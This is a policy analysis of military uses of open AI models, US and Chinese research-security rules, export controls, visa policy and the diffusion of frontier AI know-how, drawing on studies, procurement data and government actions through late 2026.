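A public model needs more work before an army can rely on it. *Training YOLO Models for Real-Time Object Detection on UAV*, a bachelor's thesis from Kyiv-Mohyla Academy in Ukraine, took the public YOLOv8 Nano, which detects everyday categories such as people and cars, and trained it further on images of military objects. The model's score rose from 0.305 to 0.736, where 1 is perfect, on a standard accuracy measure that accepts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. On a stricter measure, which also rewards more precise boxes, the score rose from 0.169 to 0.512. Much of the gain probably comes from adding categories the original model wasn't trained to detect.

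An undergraduate could do this with a free model, but good military images were harder to obtain, and those used in the thesis needed filtering and cleaning first. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same problem on a national scale. In 2022 a group of Ukrainian volunteers, later part of the Ministry of Defence, began labelling footage of Russian equipment from roadside cameras. When Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, that footage became much less useful, and the group had to start again with drone video.

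The group then wrote rules for labelling and built a large shared dataset. It kept separate test images, including some of tanks under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. It found that several small models, each for a particular kind of footage, were more accurate than one large model. Approved drone makers can train their own software on parts of the data inside a protected system, without removing the data.

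Data can also go out of date quickly. Ukraine's Zvook system uses microphones to detect drones and missiles, with AI from a company that previously generated voices for Hollywood productions. When a new type of weapon appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the software to recognise it. A foreign army could copy the published methods behind such a system, but it could not get these recent recordings from them.

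*Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that the country's forces use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets. That number does not show how many use YOLO or any other method developed at a university. But it suggests that a country can use military AI widely without building frontier models, since Ukraine has none.

Bondar finds that Russia similarly adapts open-weight language models, including Meta's Llama, France's Mistral and China's Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military use instead of developing large models from scratch. Companies released these models, but as with YOLO, their openness lets an army use them without any contact with the original developers.

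### AI Forge

The United States now wants universities to work on military AI problems that companies have neglected. In June 2026 DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced AI Forge, a research programme they developed with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) says that many problems important to national security have no immediate commercial use, so private industry does not prioritise them.

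The agencies first brought together representatives of frontier AI companies, which they do not name, and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The group agreed on 15 research challenges in three areas:

- *Interpretability* means making a model's behaviour and decisions understandable to the people operating it.
- *Control* means getting strong evidence that a model stays within set limits, and keeping people in charge of more capable models in the future.
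- *Adversarial robustness* means building AI that continues to work properly while an intelligent opponent is trying to deceive or disrupt it.

The organisers plan to revise the challenges every six months. They began by asking universities to describe their relevant skills and facilities within three weeks, so that the government could compile a list of interested institutions. This request for information did not offer any grants. A non-profit organisation was then to run a forum of universities, companies and government agencies. The forum, due to start in summer 2026, would fund and manage research projects led by universities.

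Companies are supposed to contribute computing power, models and expertise. This could ease the shortage of chips that keeps academics from studying the largest systems, though the announcement includes no budget or figure for how much computing power universities would get. Erwin Gianchandani of NSF described the plan as a way to connect companies' rapid advances, universities' research and talent, and the intelligence agencies' practical needs.

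Most of the proposed research is dual-use. Hospitals and air forces both need models that staff can understand and outsiders cannot easily fool, so AI Forge could produce safety research that is useful to everyone. But armed forces would also be more willing to depend on more reliable models, which people who object to military AI may not want.

### Military-civil fusion and the Seven Sons

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to connect civilian companies and universities with military development so that the two sides can use each other's technology. It grew out of an older policy that worked mostly in one direction. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence companies to make civilian goods, partly to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping later made it a central part of defence policy. Chinese officials now use the term less often in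 public, but McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, see no change in the underlying goals.

American officials have sometimes described China's military-civil fusion policy too narrowly. A 2020 executive order on visas defined it as actions to acquire and divert foreign technology. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, objected that this missed the main point of the policy, a large part of which concerns relations between China's own institutions, such as letting private companies compete for military contracts. Fritz (2021), who examines the role of universities in *The foundation for innovation under military-civil fusion*, judged that the policy was still at an early stage. The policy's existence is therefore poor evidence that any particular Chinese laboratory works for the military.

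The Chinese universities with the closest defence ties are known as the Seven Sons of National Defence. They are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees them, and they do a great deal of research for the armed forces and defence companies.

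### What Chinese procurement records show

McFaul and colleagues at CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 winners and studied the 338 that won at least two contracts, after combining subsidiaries with their parent organisations.

| Type of winner | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million |
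| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million |

The study does not give a single figure for universities' share. All but two of the numbers in the table come from the study. The 40 is calculated by subtraction, and the 410 is an estimate based on the state-owned companies' average contract value. On these figures, universities and research institutes won about 26% of the contracts and 11% of the disclosed value.

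The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a network of state research institutes, accounts for 92 of the 423 contracts and $19.8 million. Not counting the academy, universities and a few other laboratories won about 21% of the contracts and 6% of the value. The true share of the value is probably somewhat higher, because 36% of the contracts with research institutions had no published value, compared with just over 20% of those with companies.

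These shares cover only organisations with at least two contracts. They also count research institutes that belong to state-owned companies as companies. These institutes won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, three times as much as all the universities and independent institutes together.

The Seven Sons won 114 contracts, but civilian universities won many too.

| University | Contracts | Example of a project |
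|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical | 33 | A decision-making system that combines people and machines |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong | 15 | Control of a neural network that makes decisions |
| Harbin Engineering | 10 | Mission planning for swarms of underwater drones |
| Nanjing University of Science and Technology | 9 | A simulation controller for a dexterous robot |
| Tsinghua | 7 | Software that generates virtual targets for drones |
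| East China Normal | 5 | Navigation software for unmanned vehicles |

Some of this work is plainly for combat. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* reports that Shanghai Jiao Tong also won contracts for a maritime "kill web", a network connecting sensors and weapons, and for tracking fast-moving targets.

Lists of risky universities miss some of these suppliers. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which rates Chinese universities by their defence ties, rated 29 of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts as high or very high risk. It rated 14 as medium or low risk and did not list the other eight. East China Normal was rated low. A foreign university that avoided only those 29 could still have worked with any of the other 22.

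A university's reputation in AI is a poor predictor of how many of these contracts it wins. Northwestern Polytechnical won almost five times as many as Tsinghua, which is far better known for AI. Zhejiang province, the home of Zhejiang University, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had only five of the 331 suppliers whose location McFaul and colleagues could identify. The most capable groups may do secret work that is left out of public notices, or may have civilian customers who pay more.

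McFaul and colleagues defined AI broadly enough to include data collection and hardware that might support AI, so some of the contracts in their records may involve little advanced research. The records also lack some notices from early 2023. For May to December, the number of notices rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, a 20% increase, although McFaul and colleagues report 16%.

The contracts are also small. Those with research institutions averaged about $161,000, and all the notices with published values totaled $535.5 million, compared with military spending of several hundred billion dollars a year. The contracts are good evidence that Chinese universities do applied military work, but they do not show how much that work improves China's weapons.

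### Joint papers with defence-linked institutions

American researchers have written many papers with colleagues at Chinese institutions that have defence ties. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has investigated these links and published two sets of figures.

The Washington Stand's *China's Military Aided by American University Research* (2024) reports that the committee first found co-authors affiliated with China on more than 8,800 papers with Pentagon funding and 185 with funding from US intelligence agencies. These co-authors did not necessarily work at defence institutions. Fox News' *Hundreds of millions of US research dollars may have aided Chinese military* lists AI, hypersonic flight, nuclear physics and directed energy among the papers' many subjects.

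The House Select Committee on the CCP's narrower 2025 investigation, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money*, counts more than 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that came from Pentagon-funded projects with Chinese partners. About 800 of them involved Chinese defence entities. Salinas's *Ivy League Elite Quietly Collaborated With China's Top Defense Universities* reports that the committee found more than 140 joint papers between Harvard and the Seven Sons.

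The $2.5 billion is the total value of the grants that the papers acknowledge, and a large grant can support many papers. Dividing it by 1,400 gives about $1.8 million per paper, far more than most papers cost. The figure also does not show how much money, if any, reached a Chinese institution, so the committee's headline that billions of dollars went to fund China's military apparatus goes well beyond this evidence.

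It is also hard to judge a particular paper by its institution's defence ties. Beihang, for example, designs military aircraft and trains engineers for civil aviation. To find out how many of the 800 papers had a likely military use, someone would need to read them and check which laboratories the Chinese authors worked in. None of these counts separates AI from other fields, so they cannot show how much joint AI research there was.

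Universities have replied that such work was open and lawful. US rules largely exempt research intended for publication from export controls, and the Pentagon chose to fund the projects. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *From Ph.D. to PLA* counters that calling research "fundamental" does not make it harmless, because China's military can exploit open science.

That is true, but it is an argument against publication more than against collaboration. If the danger lies in the published result, a Chinese laboratory can use a paper written entirely by Americans just as easily. YOLO reached engineers in China without a Chinese co-author. The committee has a stronger case when it objects to the Pentagon funding research with institutions that build weapons for a rival, since a government may reasonably refuse to fund such work even if the rival gains little from it.

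The universities' defence is also incomplete, because people working on a project that obeys the law and publishes all its results can still share advice, practical skills and details of failed experiments that never appear in a paper. The University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong after the committee's 2024 report, and Berkeley ended one with Tsinghua. Neither decision shows whether such exchanges had helped the Chinese military.

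### Did the collaboration add anything?

Investigators cannot show from a joint paper alone that a collaboration gave China's military more than publication gave everyone. They would have to find something that passed between the partners and was not in the paper, such as unpublished code or data, access to special equipment, or months of training in an American laboratory. Emails, shared files and visitors' records could help establish this.

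Investigators would also need to connect what passed between the partners to a military project. They could start with the procurement notices. If a Chinese professor worked with an American group on coordinating drones and the professor's laboratory then won a contract for drone swarms, investigators could check whether the military software used anything the partners had shared privately. The connection would be weaker if the contract went to another department of the same university.

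Timing could provide further evidence. If the partner laboratory built a working system a year before equally skilled Chinese groups that had only the published paper, that would suggest the collaboration saved it time. If all the groups succeeded at about the same time, the paper was probably enough.

Comparing laboratories with and without American partners could mislead, because strong laboratories attract both foreign collaborators and military contracts. They would probably win more contracts even if they learned nothing from the collaboration. A better study would follow the same laboratories before and after a partnership began, alongside similar ones that had no partner. It could also look at what happened after universities such as Michigan and Berkeley ended their partnerships, though secret contracts would still be missing from the data.

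Investigators should also count what the American side learned. A collaboration may give a Chinese laboratory useful know-how, but it may also teach American researchers things they could not have learned from the laboratory's papers, including how good the laboratory is.

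## How governments restrict research, students and researchers

US export rules let foreign researchers, including Chinese ones, work on most university AI projects without a licence, provided the team is free to publish its results. The main restrictions apply to unpublished technology, listed organisations, Pentagon grants and visas. China also does not restrict published research, but in October 2026 it proposed controls on its most advanced AI.

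### The exemption for open research

The American exemption dates from the Cold War. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study of whether scientific information needed tighter control. The study found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a good deal of American technology, but that little of it came through universities and open publication. President Reagan's directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) therefore left the results of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that needed to keep federally funded research secret was to classify it, preferably before awarding the grant.

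The directive makes an exception for restrictions in US statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, soon complained that the new policy had a loophole. Congress can restrict unclassified research by law, and it has recently done so for Pentagon grants.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that controls dual-use exports, exempts the results of fundamental research under its current rule, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Research is fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish and share such results, and if the team has not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent or to check that it does not reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. If a sponsor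 has a general veto over publication, the results are not exempt.

The exemption covers information and software, so it does not let a professor ship a controlled computer abroad. It also covers only what the research produces, so controlled technology brought into a project stays controlled.

### Can a Chinese student join the project?

A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Under BIS's *Export* (2016), it is treated as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so a researcher who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. US permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

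A deemed export can happen without anything leaving the building. *Deemed Export*, guidance from SLAC, a national laboratory at Stanford, lists talking, hands-on training and letting someone read plans among the ways to release technology. Tacit knowledge spreads in the same ways, so the deemed export rule can apply to know-how that never appears in a paper.

A Chinese doctoral student on a student visa does not need an export licence to join an American project on training language models with less computation if the team uses public data and open-source code and plans to publish everything. This is because the materials are already public and the results are fundamental research.

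If a company offers the team its unpublished training code under a non-disclosure agreement, the team's own findings are still exempt as long as the team remains free to publish them. But the exemption does not cover the company's code, because it is not a result of the project, and letting the student read it could be a deemed export to China. University of California guidance lists a non-disclosure agreement covering controlled information as an example of when open research may need a licence.

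The university must then find out how the code is classified, because only some technology needs a licence for a Chinese national. Ordinary training code may need none, while code for designing advanced chips may well need one. If the code needs a licence, the university can apply for one or ask the company to publish the code. It might also give the student only the compiled program (object code), since the deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code.

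Keeping the student away from the code may instead cause the project to lose its exemption. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* says this happens if staff accept limits on team members' citizenship. The federal rule is more lenient, at least for government-funded work, which can still qualify if the team has met the government's conditions and is free to publish.

### Is using an AI model an export?

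In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly applied export controls to the use of AI models. It ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the order was lawful. Someone who uses a model over the internet sees its answers but never its weights or source code, so it is hard to argue that the company has released the technology. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, adds that BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside the rules. The government could reply that remote access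 allows distillation, in which people train a rival model on many of the original's answers. That danger is real, but it seems a better reason for Congress to pass a new law than for officials to stretch the existing one.

The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. If it had stayed in force, universities would probably have had to check the immigration status of every student who used the models.

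### The Entity List

The Entity List names organisations that the US government believes are acting, or may act, against its security or foreign policy interests. Exporters need a licence to send them the items specified in each entry. A committee of officials can add an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

The committee added Zhipu and nine related companies in January 2025. In its notice (Federal Register, 2025), it accused them of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research but described no particular military project. Exporters now need a licence to send these companies anything that US export rules cover, and officials will normally refuse to grant one.

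Several Chinese universities have been on the list for years. Iowa State University's *Universities on Lists of Parties of Concern* gives the year of first entry as 2001 for Beihang, 2015 for the National University of Defense Technology and 2020 for Tianjin University.

These listings restrict equipment and unpublished technology much more than ideas. BIS has confirmed that a collaboration with a listed organisation needs no licence if it stays within fundamental research. An American professor can write a paper with a colleague at Beihang, but sending Beihang a computer or a company's private code may require a licence.

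Zhipu said its addition to the US trade blacklist had no factual basis. It also said it already had the core technology it needed (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*). Zhipu floated on the stock market a year later, which shows that the blacklisting did not cut it off from capital, though it may have made American chips harder to get.

### Conditions on Pentagon grants

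A university can lose defence funding over a collaboration that export law allows. Congress has barred the Pentagon from awarding universities grants for fundamental research done with institutions on the Pentagon's Section 1286 list, or with their employees. The ban began with funds for fiscal year 2025 and now also covers 2026. A senior official can waive it case by case for national security reasons, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026).

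The Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department) describes the ban more broadly than the law does. The law concerns grants "for the specific purposes" of such a collaboration. The department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* describes the ban as covering any fundamental research that "involves" such a collaboration, as well as the use of a listed institution's equipment. A cautious university will probably follow the broader version.

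The latest list, published in July 2026, contains 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China. Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong are among the recent additions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that every institution on the list had shown problematic behaviour and that the department had documented the diversion of US research money "in many cases" (The Standard, *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears*). The list includes no evidence for individual entries.

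The list is a poor guide to which universities are strongest in AI. It includes Shanghai Jiao Tong and the University of Science and Technology of China, but not Peking, Zhejiang or Nanjing University. Tsinghua appears only through its Center for International Security and Strategy, although the university has won military AI contracts.

In August 2026 the Department of War (2026) ordered 30 American universities to audit their links with listed institutions, and with organisations connected to former Confucius Institutes, China's language and culture centres. The universities had two weeks to do so. The 30 included MIT, Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Illinois, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Research-Security Audits at 30 Academic Institutions*. The American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence.

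All 30 universities complied. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions* (2026), a reprint of the department's announcement, reports more than 80 "termination-related actions", or nearly three per university. Some ended relationships with organisations that were not on the list, so the threat of losing funds had effects beyond the formal ban. The announcement does not include the number of relationships that involved AI or had caused harm.

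### Visas

The United States may refuse entry to students whom its export rules would allow into a laboratory. In May 2020 President Trump issued a proclamation barring Chinese graduate students and researchers, but not undergraduates, with past or present ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion. The government has not published a full list of these institutions, so applicants may not know whether the ban covers them. CSET estimated in 2021 that the ban could block 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who started American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year. The Biden administration kept the proclamation, which remains in force until a president ends it.

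The three main rules depend on different facts about a person. One example is someone who took a first degree at Fudan and wants to do a doctorate in America.

| Rule | What matters | Effect on this student |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed exports | Latest citizenship or permanent residence | May need a licence to see controlled technology |
| Pentagon funding ban | Current employer | Does not apply unless Fudan still employs the student |
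| 2020 proclamation | Past or present ties to certain institutions | Depends on whether officials count Fudan among them |

Visa policy has changed direction more than once since then. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. The following month the State Department began checking all student applicants' social media. In August Trump said America would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number then enrolled.

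In September 2025 Trump also imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. The fee applied to people outside the country, and the immigration service later exempted most students already in the United States who were changing to a work visa. The original order was due to expire after 12 months, on 21 September 2026, unless he extended it, so the terms may differ for a laboratory hiring in late 2026.

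The fee burdens universities much more than AI companies. It exceeds a typical postdoctoral researcher's yearly salary but is small compared with what a leading company pays a top recruit. If a university and a company want to hire the same person from abroad, the fee favors the company.

### How Britain and Australia do it

Britain vets individual students and the subjects they plan to study. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreign postgraduates in sensitive fields, including parts of computer science, need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can apply for a visa. Citizens of the United States, the European Union and several other allied countries are exempt. The scheme began in 2007 to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In 2020 and 2021 the government extended it to advanced conventional weapons technology and to visiting researchers.

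The Guardian reported that the Foreign Office refused 1,104 people in 2022, up from 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016. The wider scope may explain much of the rise. Vetting people individually should block fewer harmless students than banning them based on their previous university, provided officials can judge research proposals well. That is hard in AI, where officials can often tell little from a proposal about how people will use the results.

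Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026) reports that Australia's foreign minister ended a joint college between the Australian National University and Shandong University on security grounds. The college had room for 1,200 students, and the government had not decided whether those already enrolled could finish their degrees.

### China's draft controls

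On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of banned and restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of AI agents built for national defence or critical infrastructure, and of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data (Associated Press, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Boston 25 News).

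Other advanced models would need an export licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes three thresholds, any one of which is enough:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train the model.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- The model ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

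No Chinese model released by late October had crossed the first threshold, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models had crossed the second, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Few university models are that large, but a small one could qualify under the third threshold if it ranked highly for training efficiency, for example.

China's proposed AI export controls would cover model weights, source code, designs and training methods. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Open-source development and joint research that uses foreign resources would qualify for automatic licences, so exporters would only have to register.

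The Chinese exemption seems narrower than the American one. The American rule covers results that a team intends to publish, while China's commerce ministry describes an exemption for technology already in the public domain. A Chinese professor sharing unpublished training code for a very large model with a co-author in Canada might therefore have to register first, even if both planned to release it later. However, China's draft is more permissive than the American order to Anthropic in one respect. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) notes that the draft leaves out access through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

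The public consultation ended on 15 November, but registration has been compulsory since the day of the announcement. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that required registration before the rules were final. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may cover publishing weights online. Developers have a reason to release large models before the final rules take effect.

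China can restrict people as well as technology. Its exit and entry law lets authorities stop citizens from leaving if their departure might harm national security or interests, and the 2023 counter-espionage law gives state security officials a similar power. Neither law singles out AI researchers. Employers can also restrict travel. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

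The draft controls would also make it harder for founders to take a company abroad. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, but Chinese regulators had the deal reversed. The draft controls would require an export licence to transfer control of such technology to a foreign owner.

### What the China Initiative did to American science

The best evidence on how restrictions affect researchers comes from the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that began in November 2018. Its stated targets were economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets, but prosecutors also charged professors with failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding. In January 2022, prosecutors dropped their case against one of these professors, the MIT mechanical engineer Gang Chen, a year after his arrest. The department ended the programme the following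 month.

In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on more than 200 million papers to find scientists with Chinese names who had started their careers in America and later moved abroad. The number who left rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share who went to China rose from 48% to 67%. According to a Stanford summary, departures increased by 75% after the China Initiative began.

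The initiative probably did not cause all of that increase, because departures were already rising before 2018. The pandemic, China's recruitment programmes and its better-funded laboratories could also have led people to leave, and the count has no comparison group to separate these causes. It may also include some moves that never happened, because different researchers can share a name.

Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had previously won federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, and many who had thought about leaving may not leave. Still, the results suggest that the programme affected many more people than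 it prosecuted.

*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Ruixue Jia and colleagues, 2024) has a stronger design. It covers more than 113,000 American scientists and the National Institutes of Health's investigations into foreign ties, which also began in 2018. Scientists who had worked with Chinese partners became less productive than those whose foreign partners were elsewhere, especially when influential papers were given more weight. Both groups worked with foreigners during the pandemic, so Covid is a less likely explanation, though it may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries.

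The effect on recruitment seems to have begun before the initiative. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019, and those who did come became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Many chose other English-speaking countries rather than China.

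None of these studies looks at AI separately, and the one by Jia and colleagues is mostly about biomedicine. AI researchers may have been easier to keep, because American companies offered them high pay and did not depend on federal grants. The Chinese AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed lived through the whole initiative, and most of them stayed. A mass departure of Chinese AI researchers is therefore unlikely, but this evidence doesn't show how many students never came or how many projects American researchers avoided.

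### Does openness train a rival?

One argument for tighter limits is that America's rivals benefit from American research and training. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, criticises the Pentagon for letting its grant holders do fundamental research with organisations it had designated as security threats. At the National Academies workshop, Patrick Gallagher noted that the 1985 policy accepted some risk when America had an overwhelming lead, and asked whether the same balance still makes sense. He also thought there were legitimate questions about training foreign researchers who then take their knowledge home.

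In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a brief for the Quincy Institute, Simon (2026) opposes broad controls based on nationality but accepts tighter ones in clearly defined sensitive areas. He accepts that China benefits from American universities but argues that America benefits more, because the universities attract able foreigners who do much of the laboratory work and then mostly stay. He calls this the "capture effect". Of the Chinese science and engineering PhDs who graduated in 2017–19, 83% were still in the United States in 2023.

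He warns that America is already losing some of this advantage. Chinese enrolment peaked at 372,000 in 2019 and had fallen nearly 30% by 2024–25, to about 266,000, based on his figures by field. Restrictions cannot explain the whole fall, because the pandemic and better universities in China must have contributed.

Suppose America turned away 100 Chinese doctoral students, of whom 83 would have stayed after graduating. It would avoid training the 17 who would have left, but it would also lose 83 researchers. Many of them would work in China instead, perhaps with less advanced training, and others would go to Britain, Canada or Singapore. A broad ban therefore seems to do America more harm than good, unless each student who would have left matters far more than each who would have stayed.

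Supporters of restrictions can reasonably answer that a few foreign students might go on to start rival companies. Moonshot's founder trained at Carnegie Mellon, and stay rates count a future founder the same as anyone else. But this argument supports stopping particular people, whom officials would have to identify while they are still students. Officials can learn little from an applicant's previous university about whether the applicant will later found a rival company.

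A weakness of the argument for openness is that it relies on stay rates from earlier graduates. If newer students leave much more often, as The Economist's figures on returning researchers suggest they may, America gains less from openness. It also matters whether returning students take home unpublished know-how or only what anyone can read in papers.

The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from the improvement in Chinese science. Gallagher's question implies that a smaller lead makes openness riskier. Philip Altbach of Boston College told Times Higher Education that collaboration becomes more important as Chinese research improves, because Americans have more to learn. Both points can be true, and which matters more probably varies by field. Where Chinese groups are level or ahead, cutting ties denies America knowledge it does not have. The case for protecting research is stronger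 where American laboratories lead through work they have not published.

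## Who holds the know-how to build frontier AI

Companies hold most of the know-how for building frontier models, and they publish less of it than they used to. Universities can still learn a great deal from the methods and models that companies release, but they mostly lack experience running very large projects and the equipment to gain it.

### Four kinds of know-how

The know-how behind a frontier model spreads in different ways depending on what form it takes. The speeds in the table are rough.

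| Know-how | How it spreads | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Papers, technical reports and code | Days to months |
| Tacit knowledge | People work together or change jobs | Months to years |
| Trained models | People download open weights | Hours, or not at all if closed |
| Organisation and equipment | Companies invest, build and hire | Years |

Published methods spread quickly because a reader needs only the paper and the skill to follow it. For example, Alibaba put Gated DeltaNet into a large model within months of the method's publication. Tacit knowledge takes much longer to acquire, but a person who has it can use it for a rival as soon as they change jobs.

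A closed model stays with its developer unless someone steals it, though outsiders can reproduce some of its abilities through distillation.

Organisation and equipment take the longest to build. A frontier developer needs a data centre, engineers who can keep many thousands of chips working on one job for months, and managers who decide which experiments get the chips. A rich company that already has the chips can save time by hiring people who have done this work before, as Meta tried to do in 2025.

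A developer needs methods, skilled staff, money and chips at the same time. DeepSeek drew on published methods, hired mostly from Chinese universities, and got money and chips from its founder's hedge fund.

### Companies disclose less

Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with fully open code. In 2020, the two groups were about the same size, according to Stanford HAI.

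In 2025, developers released 45 of the 95 models through an API (application programming interface), usually a paid connection over the internet, making this the most common release method. Developers also withheld training code for at least 35 of the other 50 models, a group that includes models with open weights.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and how people use their models after release. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the 2025 edition added new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. If the new test was harder, the comparison exaggerates the decline.

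### Fewer company papers among the most cited

Companies had six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022. Citation delay is unlikely to explain the drop, because university papers from 2024 have had just as little time to gain citations. Delay would matter only if company papers gained citations more slowly, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

Classification is a more serious problem. Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, but "industry" has only six, so at least one Google paper must be in another category. Stanford HAI counts papers written jointly by company and university researchers as collaborations. If companies wrote more of their best papers with academics, the industry count would fall even if they published as much as before.

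Missing data could also move papers between categories. OpenAlex, the source of the figures, sometimes lacks authors' affiliations, partly because some papers are signed by a group, as technical reports from large company teams often are. Two of the 2022 papers had no known sector, so the true figure for companies that year was between 19 and 21, and the fall may be slightly larger than it looks.

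A better test would count every paper with at least one company author and check the affiliations by hand, which is a small job for a hundred papers a year. Companies are probably publishing less of their influential work, since they have also become more secretive about their models, but the drop from 19 to six is too uncertain to measure the decline.

University rankings are a weaker guide to the frontier now that AI companies keep some of their methods unpublished. When Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, anyone who read the leading papers could learn much of what the best laboratories knew. Today a department can publish more papers on language models than any other without knowing how a company trained its latest model. CSRankings counts publications, so it can still help a student find active researchers, but it does not measure unpublished know-how.

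### How far open weights close the gap

Open weights spread more know-how than papers alone, because a researcher can study and adapt a model that would have cost millions to train. The performance gap between the best closed and best open models nearly disappeared in 2024 and then widened to 3.3% in 2025, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*.

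Public tests compare only released models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The gap between the best open model and the best model in existence is therefore probably larger than public tests show.

### Reproducing DeepSeek's method for $30

Technical reports from Chinese companies have made some closely held methods public. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, but did not explain in detail how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, with open weights and a paper describing its training method, but did not release the training data or code.

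The paper also covered R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason by trial and error, without worked examples to copy. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program scores each one. The training method then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If the model writes eight answers, two right (scoring 1) and six wrong (scoring 0), the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. After many rounds, R1-Zero wrote longer answers and began to check its own work.

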